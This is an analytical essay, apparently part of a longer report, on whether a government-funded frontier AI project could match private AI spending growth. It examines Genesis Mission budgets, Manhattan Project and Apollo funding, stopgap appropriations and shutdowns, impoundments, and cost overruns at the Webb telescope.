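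The Department of Energy made the first large request in April. *Artificial Intelligence and Quantum*, its budget justification for fiscal 2027, asked Congress for $1.2 billion for a new office of the same name, which would oversee Genesis. The office had received no funding before. The stated purpose was mostly to support several AI supercomputers at the Argonne and Oak Ridge laboratories, including their running costs. That month, an Energy Department official named Coe was already saying "we need a lot more", FedScoop reported.

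The Congressional Research Service says the department would have transferred the $1.2 billion from unspent money in the 2021 infrastructure law, while the House Science Committee says the President's budget reallocated it from the Office of Science. Both accounts can be true in a sense, because the infrastructure law was the legal source, but the same budget would have cut the Office of Science by $1.11 billion. The request for all the offices under Darío Gil came to $8.38 billion, only $116 million (1.4%) more than the year before, with a much larger share for AI.

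Congress didn't approve the $1.2 billion. The House committee left the new office without funding and gave the Office of Science a small increase. The science committee puts that increase at $275 million, while the House Appropriations Committee puts it at $125 million, probably because the Appropriations Committee counts $150 million from a separate 2025 law in last year's figure. The appropriators said they supported Genesis but wanted more detail about its costs and infrastructure, according to the geophysicists' association AGU (2026). The Senate also rejected the $1.2 billion, Wilkinson reported.

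On 12 November 2026, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own draft of the energy and water bill, which recommended a ceiling of about $467.8 million for Genesis-related work across three Energy Department offices. That is 39% of the President's request for the AI and quantum office alone, though the two sums cover different things. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends $467.8 million on compute in less than five days. The Senate figure is not yet law either, and the department is running on last year's funding under a stopgap.

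Gil told Wilkinson that the mission was "limited by funding at the scale of the impact we ought to be having". He called it a decade-long effort that could not reach its full scale unless Congress adopted it as its own. The Senate cut his request by more than half and the House gave it nothing, even though he had a presidential order, support in both parties and a year of lobbying behind him. Those cuts are stronger evidence than his complaint, because officials who run programmes nearly always want more money.

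### Five billion dollars from fifteen agencies

Much larger figures came from outside the Energy Department. On 22 July 2026, the White House announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments to Genesis. Over 15 agencies would contribute research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and research facilities, according to *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The announcement did not separate new money from old.

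Two agencies account for about $2 billion of the headline total. The Defense Department said it was on track to commit over $200 million in fiscal 2026 and over $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027, as Skinner reported for the research-policy group SSTI. The National Science Foundation promised $380 million for automated laboratories, to be set up with the private Astera Institute, plus up to about $180 million for data, according to the trade outlet GovConWire. Congress had not passed any funding for fiscal 2027 when the Defense Department gave its $1.3 billion figure, so about a quarter of the headline total was an agency's forecast of its own future budget.

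The department planned to raise spending on one item in the defence pledge, a biosecurity computing project, from $30 million to $150 million in a single year. Such a fivefold rise would keep pace with growth at the AI frontier, but it is possible when the extra $120 million is a very small share of the parent budget.

*U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that on the day of the announcement, the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told lawmakers that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027. If so, most of the money for Genesis has to come from other research. Zhang reported that Gil denied diverting research funds. Whether Gil is right depends on whether the researchers who lost a grant under the old label got one under the new label. It is fairly clear, though, that the money was already in the budget.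 *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the Washington science policy think tank IFP, also traces most of the funding for the research competition to the department's regular appropriations and its laboratories' internal research funds.

Industry partners moved faster than Congress. The Department of Energy (2026) counted over $800 million in partner commitments in July, and by late November Wilkinson put industry's share at $2.5 billion. Most of this is computing time, access to models, and tokens (the units in which AI companies sell use of their models) rather than cash. *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) reports that Microsoft's $60 million consists of $40 million in cloud credits over three years and $20 million in engineering and other support. The credits presumably cost Microsoft less than $40 million to provide.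 Microsoft also keeps the hardware, so the credits help scientists without giving the government any frontier compute of its own.

| Announced | Amount | New money? |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025, budget reconciliation law | $265 million for AI at the Energy Department | Yes, but Congress voted it before Genesis existed |
| December 2025 | $320 million | Largely existing programmes |
| March 2026 | $293 million | Mostly from existing research budgets |
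| April 2026, President's request | $1.2 billion | Unspent money from an older law; Congress refused |
| July 2026, all agencies | Over $5 billion | Mixed, and over $1.3 billion of it not yet voted |
| November 2026, Senate draft | Up to $467.8 million | Not yet law, and partly a limit on existing offices |
| November 2026, industry total | $2.5 billion | New to the government, but largely in kind |

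These sums overlap, so adding them would count some dollars twice. The clearest new federal money is the $265 million in the first row, which IFP splits into $150 million for civilian science and $115 million for the nuclear security agency. Congress also raised the Office of Science's budget for advanced computing by 8% in fiscal 2026, from $1.04 billion to $1.12 billion.

Genesis is only a partial test of premise 3, because its leaders never asked Congress for a frontier-sized budget. The White House also asked for the AI money while cutting biology and materials research that many members of Congress wanted to keep, and a request without those cuts might have done better. Still, Genesis is the closest thing the United States has to a public AI project, and in its first year it grew mainly by drawing on the budgets of neighboring programs.

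### The Manhattan Project

The best evidence against premise 3 is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Deborah Stine of the Congressional Research Service collected its yearly costs in a 2009 comparison with Apollo and energy research. Spending was $16 million in 1942, $344 million in 1943 and $939 million in 1944. It rose more than twentyfold in one year and nearly threefold in the next, which is faster than any rate in the private AI industry today. At its peak, the project took about 0.4% of GDP and 1% of federal spending.

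The war made this possible because the government was spending more than two-fifths of GDP and borrowing heavily to do it. In a budget that size, even a billion dollars was easy to overlook. The officials in charge also believed that Germany might build a bomb first.

Secrecy removed most of the remaining obstacles. The first money came from funds that President Roosevelt could spend at his discretion. Later the War Department put the project's costs in broad Army accounts with uninformative names, and most members of Congress voted for the funding without knowing what it would buy. In February 1944, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, General George Marshall and the science adviser Vannevar Bush told three House leaders about the bomb, and the leaders agreed to get the money approved without telling their colleagues what it was for. Stimson had earlier persuaded Senator Harry Truman, who was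 investigating waste in war contracts, to leave the project alone.

Because the bomb's budget was secret, people whose programmes lost money to it couldn't complain, and nobody could object to the overrun. In December 1942, Bush gave Roosevelt an estimate of about $400 million, and by the end of 1946 the project had cost $2.2 billion. In an open budget, a fivefold increase would have brought months of hearings. By 1945 some members of Congress were still asking questions, and the War Department took a few of them to see the plant at Oak Ridge.

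The US government could still hide some of an AI project's budget, because Congress votes on classified intelligence programmes whose details few members see. Hiding the project itself would be harder, because a frontier data centre draws as much power as a city and only a few companies make the chips.

Spending on the Manhattan Project also fell quickly, to $610 million in 1945 and $281 million in 1946, because the plants had been built and the war was over. The budget had grown rapidly for only two years.

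### Apollo

Apollo is the better counterexample for a frontier AI project, because Congress paid for it openly and in peacetime. After the Soviet Union put Yuri Gagarin into orbit in April 1961, President Kennedy asked Congress to commit to landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. He said this would cost an extra $7 billion to $9 billion over five years. The table uses NASA's historical budget figures.

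| Fiscal year | NASA total, $ billion | Change | Apollo programme, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 0.96 | | under 0.01 |
| 1962 | 1.83 | +89% | 0.16 |
| 1963 | 3.67 | +101% | 0.62 |
| 1964 | 5.10 | +39% | 2.27 |
| 1965 | 5.25 | +3% | 2.61 |
| 1966 | 5.18 | −1% | 2.97 |
| 1967 | 4.97 | −4% | 2.92 |
| 1968 | 4.59 | −8% | 2.56 |
| 1969 | 4.00 | −13% | 2.03 |

The Apollo column overstates the early growth because NASA at first paid for some of the rockets and facilities under other headings. NASA's total budget is a more reliable measure, and it roughly doubled two years in a row. Congress had already raised it by more than 80% in fiscal 1961, partly because NASA took over the Army's rocket team. Overall, Congress increased this civilian science agency's budget about tenfold in four years.

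Several things helped NASA's budget grow. Voters could see that the Soviet Union was ahead in space, and Kennedy had set a goal and a deadline that made success easy to judge. NASA's contracts created jobs in many states. After Kennedy's murder, the Moon landing also became a way to honour him. His successor, Lyndon Johnson, had championed the space programme since his years in the Senate.

Even so, Congress began to resist early. For fiscal 1964, it gave NASA $5.1 billion of the $5.7 billion Kennedy had requested. The agency's budget peaked in fiscal 1965, four years before the first Moon walk. Apollo's own spending peaked in 1966, at about 0.4% of GDP, and by 1971 it had fallen by 69%, to $0.91 billion. In 1970, NASA cancelled the last three planned landings. By then the United States had beaten the Soviet Union to the Moon, and the Vietnam War and Johnson's social programmes were competing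 for the money.

Apollo's budget fell partly because NASA had finished designing the rockets and building the launch sites, and so needed less money. A frontier AI project would not reach a similar point as long as companies kept increasing their spending. Its budget would have to keep rising through the years in which Apollo's levelled off and then fell.

Rivalry with China could now increase federal AI budgets as rivalry with the Soviet Union increased space budgets. At a Washington think tank, Gil praised Congress's "fantastic support" and said that staying ahead of China would take more, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*. Congress has not yet responded with a vote like those that funded Apollo, although no Chinese achievement in AI has alarmed the American public quite as Gagarin's flight did.

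Without an emergency, even rapid growth in public science funding is much slower. Between fiscal 1998 and 2003, Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health from about $13.7 billion to $27.1 billion, with strong support from both parties. Researchers still remember this period as a golden age, but the budget grew by less than 15% a year and then stagnated for more than a decade.

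### The growth rates side by side

Suppose a public project and a private developer each spend $10 billion this year. The public budget grows by 5% a year, which is generous by the standards of the House energy bill, and the developer doubles its spending every year. After three years, the public project's annual budget is $11.6 billion and the developer spends $80 billion a year.

Suppose the legislature doubles the public budget in the first year in response to an emergency, and growth then returns to 5%. The next table adds this case, a project whose budget grows as NASA's did from 1961, and a private sector that grows by a factor of 1.6.

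| $ billion | Public, 5% a year | Public, one doubling | Public, on NASA's path | Private, × 1.6 a year | Private, doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Year 1 | 10.5 | 20 | 18.9 | 16 | 20 |
| Year 2 | 11.0 | 21 | 38.1 | 25.6 | 40 |
| Year 3 | 11.6 | 22.1 | 52.9 | 41.0 | 80 |
| Year 4 | 12.2 | 23.2 | 54.5 | 65.5 | 160 |
| Year 5 | 12.8 | 24.3 | 53.7 | 104.9 | 320 |

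If a private developer doubles its spending every year, the emergency vote delays the public project's relative decline by exactly one year. In year 3, the project has $22.1 billion and the developer has $80 billion, the same ratio as in year 2 without the extra money. If the developer grows at the slower rate, the emergency doubling of the project's budget puts it ahead in year 1, but it falls behind in year 2.

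The NASA path does much better, staying ahead of the slower private rate for three years and nearly level with the faster one for two. It falls behind in year 4 because its growth stopped, but by then the project would already be five times its original size. A government that could repeat Apollo would therefore have a real chance of keeping up for about three years. It could also start from a higher level, since 0.4% of today's American GDP is well over $100 billion a year.

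The record supports the word "rarely" in premise 3. The Manhattan Project and Apollo are the two clear cases in American science of a legislature matching the frontier's growth for more than a year. Both depended on fear of a foreign rival, and their rapid growth ended within about four years. The premise should be convincing if private spending is expected to keep multiplying into the 2030s. It is much weaker if private growth is expected to stall by 2029, because a single Apollo-sized burst might then be enough.

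## Stopgap budgets, shutdowns and withheld funds

Premise 4 is that budget fights interrupt public projects for reasons unrelated to the projects. Even a legislature that agrees to an Apollo-sized increase may pass it months late. In the United States, the interruption is usually a continuing resolution or a funding lapse, but sometimes Congress approves the money on time and the White House stops the agency from committing it.

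### What an agency can do under a stopgap

American agencies are working under a stopgap that runs out on 11 December 2026. Smith (2026), in *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*, reports that Congress passed it on 1 September, a month before the fiscal year began, because both parties wanted to avoid another shutdown like the one in 2025. None of the twelve regular appropriations bills had cleared Congress by then.

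A stopgap usually funds programmes at a rate set by Congress, typically last year's appropriation, rather than giving a dollar figure for each. The White House budget office then releases a share of that amount in proportion to the length of the stopgap. The current one covers 72 days, so a project that had $1 billion last year can commit about $197 million before 11 December. The agency has to charge this amount against the full-year appropriation when that passes, so it isn't extra money.

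A stopgap can also continue spending rates older than last year's. According to the Congressional Research Service, the stopgap of November 2025 continued the rates of fiscal 2025. Those rates came from a full-year continuing resolution that had mostly copied fiscal 2024, so in January 2026 many agencies were still spending at rates Congress had settled in March 2024. Private spending that grew by a factor of 1.6 a year would have multiplied by about 2.4 over those 22 months.

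An agency under a stopgap can't begin or resume a project that had no funding the year before. It also can't commit most of the year's money in the first few weeks, even if it did so the year before, and may take only the most limited steps needed to keep existing work going. Congress writes these rules so that agencies don't settle questions it has yet to decide. Since fiscal 2010, stopgaps have also barred the Defense Department from raising production rates above the previous year's, according to GAO's *Defense Budget* (2026).

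The stopgap rules protect some projects and hold back others. Smith notes that the present stopgap keeps NASA at $24.4 billion, although the President asked for only $18.8 billion. The Space Force has to wait for the increase it was hoping for, from $32 billion to $71 billion. The Energy Department's proposed AI and quantum office also has to wait, since it would presumably count as a new start.

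Congress can write exceptions, called anomalies, into a stopgap. According to *White House Sends Congress ‘Anomalies’ Requests for Stopgap Funding* (Rosenberg, 2026), on 23 November the White House sent Congress a 12-page list of the anomalies it wanted in the next stopgap. It asked for more than $21 billion for two submarine programmes, $5 billion for the Golden Dome missile defence system and $2 billion for NASA's Artemis Moon programme. Given the size of these requests, a president who considered a frontier AI project urgent could ask for an anomaly large enough to contribute significantly to its funding.

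Congress would still have to agree, and the project would compete with other requests. The list already covered 22 Pentagon programmes, and the White House said more requests were coming. Even Golden Dome, one of the President's favourite projects, needed an anomaly to continue production begun under a 2025 law, according to the White House.

### How much stopgaps delay purchases

The Defense Department worked under stopgap budgets in 37 of the 49 fiscal years from 1977 to 2025. GAO first published a figure of 45 and corrected it in February 2026. The government as a whole used stopgaps in more years than the department did, because Congress sometimes passes the defence bill on time but others late.

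In spring 2024, GAO surveyed 90 weapons programmes about the effects of stopgap budgets in fiscal years 2022 to 2024, and 74 replied. Thirty-six reported delays, such as late contracts or deliveries, and 22 reported financial effects, such as disrupted funding. Seventeen reported both. The remaining 33 reported little or no effect.

GAO chose the programmes from among thousands because they had large budgets or large changes in funding, so the survey can't show how common delays are across the department. Delays are probably less common among programmes with smaller or steadier budgets. But a frontier AI project would have a large budget that changed a lot every year, so the surveyed programmes are the right comparison. A more serious problem is that the answers came from programme officials, who have some reason to blame Congress for late deliveries.

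GAO also collected examples of higher costs. Officials at a base in San Antonio expected a maintenance contract to cost $579,000, but after they put it off during a stopgap, the new quote was $1,445,000. The Marine Corps paid $17.7 million more for amphibious vehicles over three years because exchange rates moved while it waited to place orders. In an older case from GAO's *Budget Issues* (2018), a delayed prison contract cost about $5.4 million extra. Apart from the San Antonio contract, these increases look small relative to the total costs. Some delayed purchases must also have become cheaper, but officials would not have reported those to GAO as a problem.

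GAO compared military spending in years when stopgaps lasted more than three months with spending in years when they were shorter or absent. By the end of April, the average Air Force procurement line had committed 29.9% of its eventual total in the long-stopgap years, compared with 44.5% in the other years. For research and development, the gap across the three military departments was about 12 percentage points. In the long-stopgap years, the departments then committed more than usual in August and September, which suggests that much of the money was delayed rather than lost.

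The procurement comparison uses 6,903 observations, but they come from only nine fiscal years, and the stopgap in a given year lasted equally long for every budget line. Other differences between those years, such as changes in priorities or leadership, could therefore account for part of the gap. Only one of the years had no stopgap, which is not enough to estimate how much faster the department would buy if Congress always passed appropriations on time. GAO warns that in many cases the available data don't allow anyone to measure the effects of stopgaps precisely.

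*Measuring the Effects of Federal Budget Dysfunction* (Brien, Letterle and Kantner, 2023) examined individual Marine Corps purchase orders from 2016 to 2019, including how many orders officials started, how long reviews took and how much each request was worth. Stopgaps affected orders for services much more than orders for goods. If that holds for computing, an agency that buys its own chips might have less trouble than one that rents capacity from a cloud company. However, these were ordinary purchases by an established organisation, and a multibillion-dollar cluster would attract far more legal scrutiny.

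Civilian managers seem to cope with stopgap budgets. GAO's 2022 study *Federal Budget* looked at three programmes that help poor households with rent and heating and support colleges with many Black students. Managers complained of slower hiring, uncertainty and paperwork, but all three programmes kept going without major disruption. The heating programme can get permission to hand out 90% of last year's amount at the start of the year. Funding at last year's rate suits these programmes because they need roughly the same amount every year, so they are poor evidence about a project whose budget needs to double.

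### A chip order planned for October

Suppose an agency plans to order $1.2 billion of chips on 1 October 2026, for delivery the following April. It had no money for them in fiscal 2026, so the order is a new start. Congress extends the stopgap and doesn't pass the full-year bill until mid-March. The money then has to go through the White House budget office and the department, so the agency signs the order on 31 March. The chips arrive in October 2027, six months late.

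A wait until March is fairly normal. GAO's tally of stopgaps implies that in seven of the 15 fiscal years from 2011 to 2025, the Defense Department was still under a stopgap in mid-March or had been until a day or two before. The wait can be much longer. Congress never passed the regular bills for fiscal 2025, and a civilian project that had expected its first money in October 2024 could have waited until January 2026.

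The next table shows how the same order would fare if Congress had provided money earlier or granted an exception.

| Money for the chips before October 2026 | What the agency can commit by mid-March | When it can order |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | End of March |
| None, but Congress grants an anomaly | The sum in the anomaly | When that stopgap becomes law |
| $120 million in fiscal 2026, for a first batch | About $54 million | Under 5% of the chips by mid-March, the rest at the end of the month |
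| All $1.2 billion in fiscal 2026, still available | All of it | October |

Starting with a small first batch lets the agency avoid the ban on new starts, but not the limit on its rate of spending. It can order everything in October without an exception only if Congress appropriated the full price a year earlier and made the money available for more than one year.

The drawback is that the agency has to know what it wants much sooner. Agencies sent their fiscal 2026 requests to the White House in about September 2024, two years before this order and before Nvidia had shipped its Blackwell chips in volume. An official could have requested money for whatever chips were best in 2026, but she would have had to guess the amount, and Congress prefers requests that specify what the money will buy.

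The definition of "new" may be open to some argument. Brien and colleagues cite legal guidance that the Army can buy a product under a stopgap if the Air Force already buys it, because the ban applies to the Defense Department as a whole. The Energy Department already runs AI supercomputers, so its lawyers might describe a new cluster as an expansion of existing work. The department would then be allowed to buy the chips but would still not have enough money for them.

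If private spending grows by a factor of 1.6 a year, it rises by about 26% in six months. An agency order that would have matched a competitor's in October is then only 79% of what the competitor orders in March. If private spending doubles every year, the figure is 71%. The agency may get better chips for its money by waiting, but a competitor ordering in March gets the same benefit.

These losses don't build up if the same delay happens every year. The project stays six months behind, at about 79% or 71% of where it would have been, whereas a project with a slowly growing budget falls further behind each year. Premise 4 is therefore less damaging than premise 3, and it matters most once a legislature has agreed to let the project grow quickly. A project due for a 5% increase loses little from six months at last year's rate, but one due to double can spend only half of its planned budget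 until March.

### When funding lapses

If Congress passes neither a regular bill nor a stopgap, the Antideficiency Act forbids agencies to commit money they don't have. It also bars them from accepting unpaid work, except in emergencies that threaten life or property. An agency sends most of its affected staff home, while guards, air traffic controllers and others whose work the law exempts keep working without pay until the lapse ends. Under a 2019 law, both groups then receive back pay, so the government pays the staff it sent home for time they didn't work.

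Federal agencies have had three funding lapses since October 2025. The dates come from the Congressional Research Service and Trapnell's *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (2026).

| Lapse | Length | Agencies affected | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 October to 11 November 2025 | 42 days (the press usually counts 43) | Those under all twelve bills | Health insurance subsidies |
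| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | 4 days | Those under six unfinished bills | Immigration enforcement |
| 14 February to 30 April 2026 | 76 days | Homeland Security | Immigration enforcement |

None of these disputes was about science. NASA, the National Science Foundation and the Energy Department went through only the first lapse, because Congress had passed their full-year funding bills before the end of January. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, also went through the four-day lapse, half of which fell on a weekend.

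During the first lapse, which lasted 42 days, NASA sent home about 15,000 of its 18,000 employees, although it kept people working on Artemis. The National Science Foundation stopped making new grants. A furloughed federal employee missed 28 working days, about a ninth of a normal working year. Even the 16-day shutdown of 2013 disrupted clinical trials, according to GAO.

Most of the Energy Department's national laboratories stayed open during the autumn 2025 shutdown because they are run by contractors and still had money from earlier appropriations. A lapse in appropriations stops new money, but it doesn't cancel old money that Congress made available for several years or without a time limit. If an agency has already committed enough money to a contract, the contractor can usually keep working and bill later. A public AI project could keep a data centre running for weeks or months in the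 same way if it had paid in advance for power and technicians.

This protection lasts only until the earlier funds run out. On 20 October 2025, the National Nuclear Security Administration furloughed about 1,400 of its own staff, while its contractors kept working. A laboratory that stays open can still lose time if the federal officials who must approve its next contract are furloughed.

Another funding lapse could begin on 12 December. On 30 November, Trapnell reported that most lawmakers expected a further stopgap rather than finished bills. The White House has suggested funding the government until 31 March, and some Democrats would prefer February. Four senators want any stopgap to bar spending on the war with Iran. Like the earlier dispute over health insurance, this demand has little to do with supercomputers.

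Companies can also lose access to money through no fault of their own, for example when a fall in the stock market forces them to postpone a share sale. They can prepare by saving, as Anthropic has done, but an agency can't build up a reserve from funds it must commit within one fiscal year.

### Countries that don't shut down

Britain, Germany, France, Spain and Canada have no American-style shutdowns. In Britain, the House of Commons votes departments an advance before the new financial year starts, usually about 45% of the current year's amount. In Spain, the old budget continues automatically if parliament fails to pass a new one. The parliamentary country that came closest to a shutdown was probably Australia in 1975, when the Senate refused to pass the budget and the government was weeks from running out of money. The governor-general dismissed the prime minister, and the Senate passed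 the budget the same day.

A country without shutdowns can still have a version of the ban on new starts. When a budget is late, Germany's constitution lets the government keep paying its existing obligations and continue building projects and purchases that an earlier budget approved. The Bundestag didn't pass the 2025 budget until September of that year, so ministries could start very little new work for almost nine months. The European Union can spend up to one-twelfth of the previous year's budget each month until it agrees on a new one. In either place, our October chip order might well be late too, but the laboratory could stay open.

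### Money that Congress votes and the White House withholds

GAO's *Impoundment Control Act* defines an impoundment as any action or inaction by the executive branch that delays or withholds money Congress has provided. The 1974 law of that name allows two kinds. A deferral temporarily delays spending, for example to save money when requirements change, and can't last beyond the end of the fiscal year. In a rescission, the president asks Congress to cancel money permanently. He can withhold it for 45 days while Congress considers the request, then must release it unless Congress has agreed.

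Some delays don't count as impoundments. In 2017, the Energy Department held up new awards from its advanced energy research agency for several months while it checked them against the new administration's priorities. GAO accepted the delay because the department worked quickly and released nearly all of the money.

GAO concluded, however, that the NIH broke the law in 2025. After President Trump ordered agencies to end work related to diversity and gender, the NIH terminated more than 1,800 grants between February and June. For about six weeks it also published none of the notices that the law requires before most grant review meetings. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* (2025) reports that the NIH committed almost $8 billion less from February to June than in the same months of 2024, a fall of 38%. The department replied that it had since caught up with its reviews.

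The courts gave researchers only partial relief. On 21 August 2025, the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to let the government terminate more than $783 million in NIH grants, according to the University of Washington's *Supreme Court Rules on NIH Grant Cancellation* (2025). The majority held that disputes over terminated grants belong in the Court of Federal Claims. That court can award money but generally can't order an agency to restore a grant, and a laboratory might win its case there years after its staff had left.

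The Court refused to revive the internal guidance behind the terminations, as Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Stays District Court Order Vacating NIH Grant Terminations* (2025) notes. Justice Barrett cast the deciding vote on both questions. Four of her colleagues would have granted the government's entire request and the other four would have denied all of it, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association*. The order settled only what would happen while the litigation continued. *NIH Grant Terminations Upheld, For Now*, from COSSA, an association of social science societies, mentions a similar ruling that August on National Science Foundation grants.

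The White House has also found a way to cancel money without waiting for Congress. In a pocket rescission, the president asks for a cancellation so late in the fiscal year that the money expires before Congress's 45-day review period ends. In 2025, the administration did this with more than $4 billion in foreign aid. The Supreme Court let it withhold the money but said its order was not "a final determination on the merits", according to Roll Call's *Trump’s funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026).

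On 25 September 2026, the administration used the method again on $810 million. Roll Call's *White House cancels health, education funds approved by Congress* (2026) reports that most of this was for refugee programmes and only $28 million was for health research. Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, said the White House had held the money back for months so that it could cancel it. Four days later, GAO told Congress in *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* that the president may not withhold money until it expires.

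The White House disagrees, arguing that the law doesn't expressly forbid pocket rescissions. Its budget director, Russell Vought, dismissed GAO as partisan. GAO has the power to sue, but unless it does, its opinion will probably have little practical effect. This problem is common in the field. *The Crisis of Appropriations Law* (2026), an article in the *Washington University Law Review*, notes that appropriations law is often exempt from judicial review.

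Money with no expiry date is safe from a pocket rescission because it doesn't expire at the end of September, but the executive can still delay spending it. GAO found that the Energy Department broke the law by delaying 2025 money of this kind, meant for school energy projects, for policy reasons. Money with no expiry date therefore protects a laboratory less well against a president who doesn't want to fund it than against a shutdown.

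Withheld funds fit premise 4 less well than shutdowns do. A shutdown stops good and bad projects alike, while the White House withheld most of these grants because it disliked their subjects. A president who had founded a frontier AI project would be unlikely to withhold its funds, but a successor might, and a ten-year project would span at least two presidential elections. A signed chip order would not fully protect the project, because federal contracts normally let the government cancel for its own convenience and pay the supplier's costs. Even after the chips arrived, a new president could withhold the money for electricity and staff.

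## Rising costs and the threat of cancellation: the James Webb telescope and the Super Collider

In January 2026, Congress rejected nearly every cut the White House had proposed to NASA's science missions. The only mission it gave up was Mars Sample Return, a plan to bring Martian rocks to Earth, according to The Planetary Society's *The Space Advocate Newsletter, January 2026* (2026). By then the mission was expected to cost $11 billion (Semafor, *NASA won't bring back Mars sample*, 2026). This looks like a clear case of Premise 5, that rising costs put public projects at political risk. But other projects have gone far over budget and survived, and a rising price doesn't always mean the work has gone badly.

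### Why the price goes up

A project's expected cost can rise because the first estimate was too low, its sponsors expanded the project, or prices in general went up. Any remaining increase comes from mistakes, technical trouble and delay. Legislators mostly see only the total increase, without a breakdown by cause.

The usual starting figure for Mars Sample Return is $5.3 billion, from the National Academies' 2022 survey of priorities in planetary science. George Scott was NASA's acting inspector general at the time of his testimony to Congress, and Scott (2024), in *Advancing Scientific Discovery*, listed several problems with that figure:

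- It covered only spending between 2023 and 2032.
- It included a laboratory for the samples, which NASA's own estimates for the mission left out.
- It assumed that Europe would provide a rover to fetch the samples. In 2022, NASA replaced the rover with helicopters that it would build itself.
- It assumed inflation of 2%, when the actual rate from mid-2021 to early 2023 was between 5% and almost 9%.

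The inflation error was fairly small. Price growth of 7% a year instead of 2% for 20 months would add about 8% to the estimate, or a little over $400 million. The missing years and the extra hardware probably account for more of the increase, so the apparent doubling from $5.3 billion to $11 billion overstates the price increase for the same mission.

Scott also blamed a "culture of optimism" at NASA. A low estimate helps a project get started, and the people who made the estimate have often moved on by the time the bills arrive.

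### How a flat budget raises the total

Most large projects need little money while a small team designs them, a lot while contractors build the parts, and less during testing. Appropriators tend to stay close to last year's figure, so funding often varies less from year to year than the work requires.

Suppose a telescope needs $600 million of work over three years: $150 million in the first year, $300 million in the second, and $150 million in the third. It also needs a core team that costs $50 million a year for as long as the project lasts. If the money comes when the project needs it, the telescope costs $750 million.

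Now suppose the agency can spare only $200 million a year. In the second year, the project pays its team and does half of the planned work. The other half costs more when done late, because finished parts sit idle until the missing ones arrive and contractors have to keep or retrain their staff. If that half costs twice as much, the project spends years 3 and 4 catching up and does its final $150 million of work in year 5.

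| $ million | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money when needed | 200 | 350 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Flat budget | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 1,000 |

The flat budget saves $150 million in year 2 and adds $250 million to the total. Of that increase, $150 million is the extra cost of the late work and $100 million pays the team for two more years. If late work costs three times as much, the project takes six years and costs $1.2 billion.

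The flat budget also leaves no reserve for surprises. If a mirror cracks in year 2 and costs $50 million to replace, the project has to put off $50 million of other work, which will later cost $100 million. The crack then adds at least $100 million to the total cost, compared with $50 million if the project had a reserve.

The multiple of two to three comes from the James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) Independent Comprehensive Review Panel's *Final Report* (2010). The figure is the judgement of experienced engineers and managers, and nobody has measured it across many projects. It probably applies best to machines like Webb, whose parts depend heavily on each other.

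A more recent example is Dragonfly, a nuclear-powered drone that NASA plans to fly on Saturn's moon Titan. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Management of the Dragonfly Project* (2025), NASA decided in September 2020 to delay the launch by nine months because it couldn't fully fund the original plan. The new plan cost $186 million more. In March 2023, the design met all the technical criteria at a major review, but NASA didn't have the budget to build it on schedule and ordered another plan, which added $704 million and 13 months.

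Across four plans, the costs under the lead scientist's control rose from $1.64 billion to $2.54 billion. Funding contributed to the increase, as did the pandemic, inflation, a larger rocket and a better understanding of the technical problems, but the inspector general doesn't divide the increase among them. By July 2025, the project's reserves did not cover its known risks, and its managers planned to delay testing and payments to contractors. In April 2026, NASA agreed to release about $216 million that headquarters had held back, according to *NASA* (2026), GAO's latest review of the agency's major projects.

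### The James Webb telescope

Webb is an infrared telescope with a 6.5-metre mirror, about a million miles from Earth. Its cost rose at different times for all of these reasons. The table gives NASA's share of the cost, which leaves out European and Canadian contributions such as the rocket.

| Date of estimate | Total, $ billion | Planned launch | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.0 | 2007 | Early estimate from the National Academy of Sciences |
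| March 2005 | 4.5 | 2013 | NASA's revised estimate |
| April 2009 | 4.96 | June 2014 | First formal baseline, including 0.58 for operations |
| October 2010 | 6.5 | September 2015 | Review panel's estimate for the earliest possible launch |
| 2011 | 8.84 | October 2018 | Second baseline |
| June 2018 | 9.66 | March 2021 | Third baseline, including 8.80 for design and construction |
| December 2021 | About 10 | Launched | Expected total at launch |

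The size of Webb's overrun depends on which cost estimate is used for comparison. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that a speaker at a 2018 House hearing said Webb would cost 19 times its original price. Its final cost was about ten times the 2001 estimate but only twice the 2009 baseline. Consumer prices rose by about half between 2001 and 2021, so inflation explains little of the increase over the 2001 estimate. The 2009 figure is the best for testing premise 5 because it was the first that NASA formally promised to Congress.

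Yearly budget limits had already added to the telescope's cost. GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2012) traces about half of the 2005 cost increase to a 22-month delay. NASA lost twelve of those months waiting for a decision on the rocket and ten because of budget limits in 2006 and 2007. If each month of delay cost the same, the budget limits caused a little under a quarter of the increase. More than a third came from new requirements and other changes.

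In 2010, Senator Barbara Mikulski, who chaired the subcommittee that funds NASA, asked for an independent review of Webb. The panel praised the telescope's engineering and blamed its budgeting and management. The project had not re-estimated its costs from scratch before the 2009 baseline, and it had left out problems its managers already knew about. NASA had an independent estimate $500 million higher than the one it approved. The project then rated its own costs "red" in seven of the next nine quarters, but senior managers thought the contractor was to blame.

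NASA had also scheduled the reserves too late. They were 17% of the planned budget in 2009 but more than 90% in each year from 2011 to 2013. Webb therefore had the least protection when its contractors were busiest, and its managers kept postponing work to stay within each year's limit.

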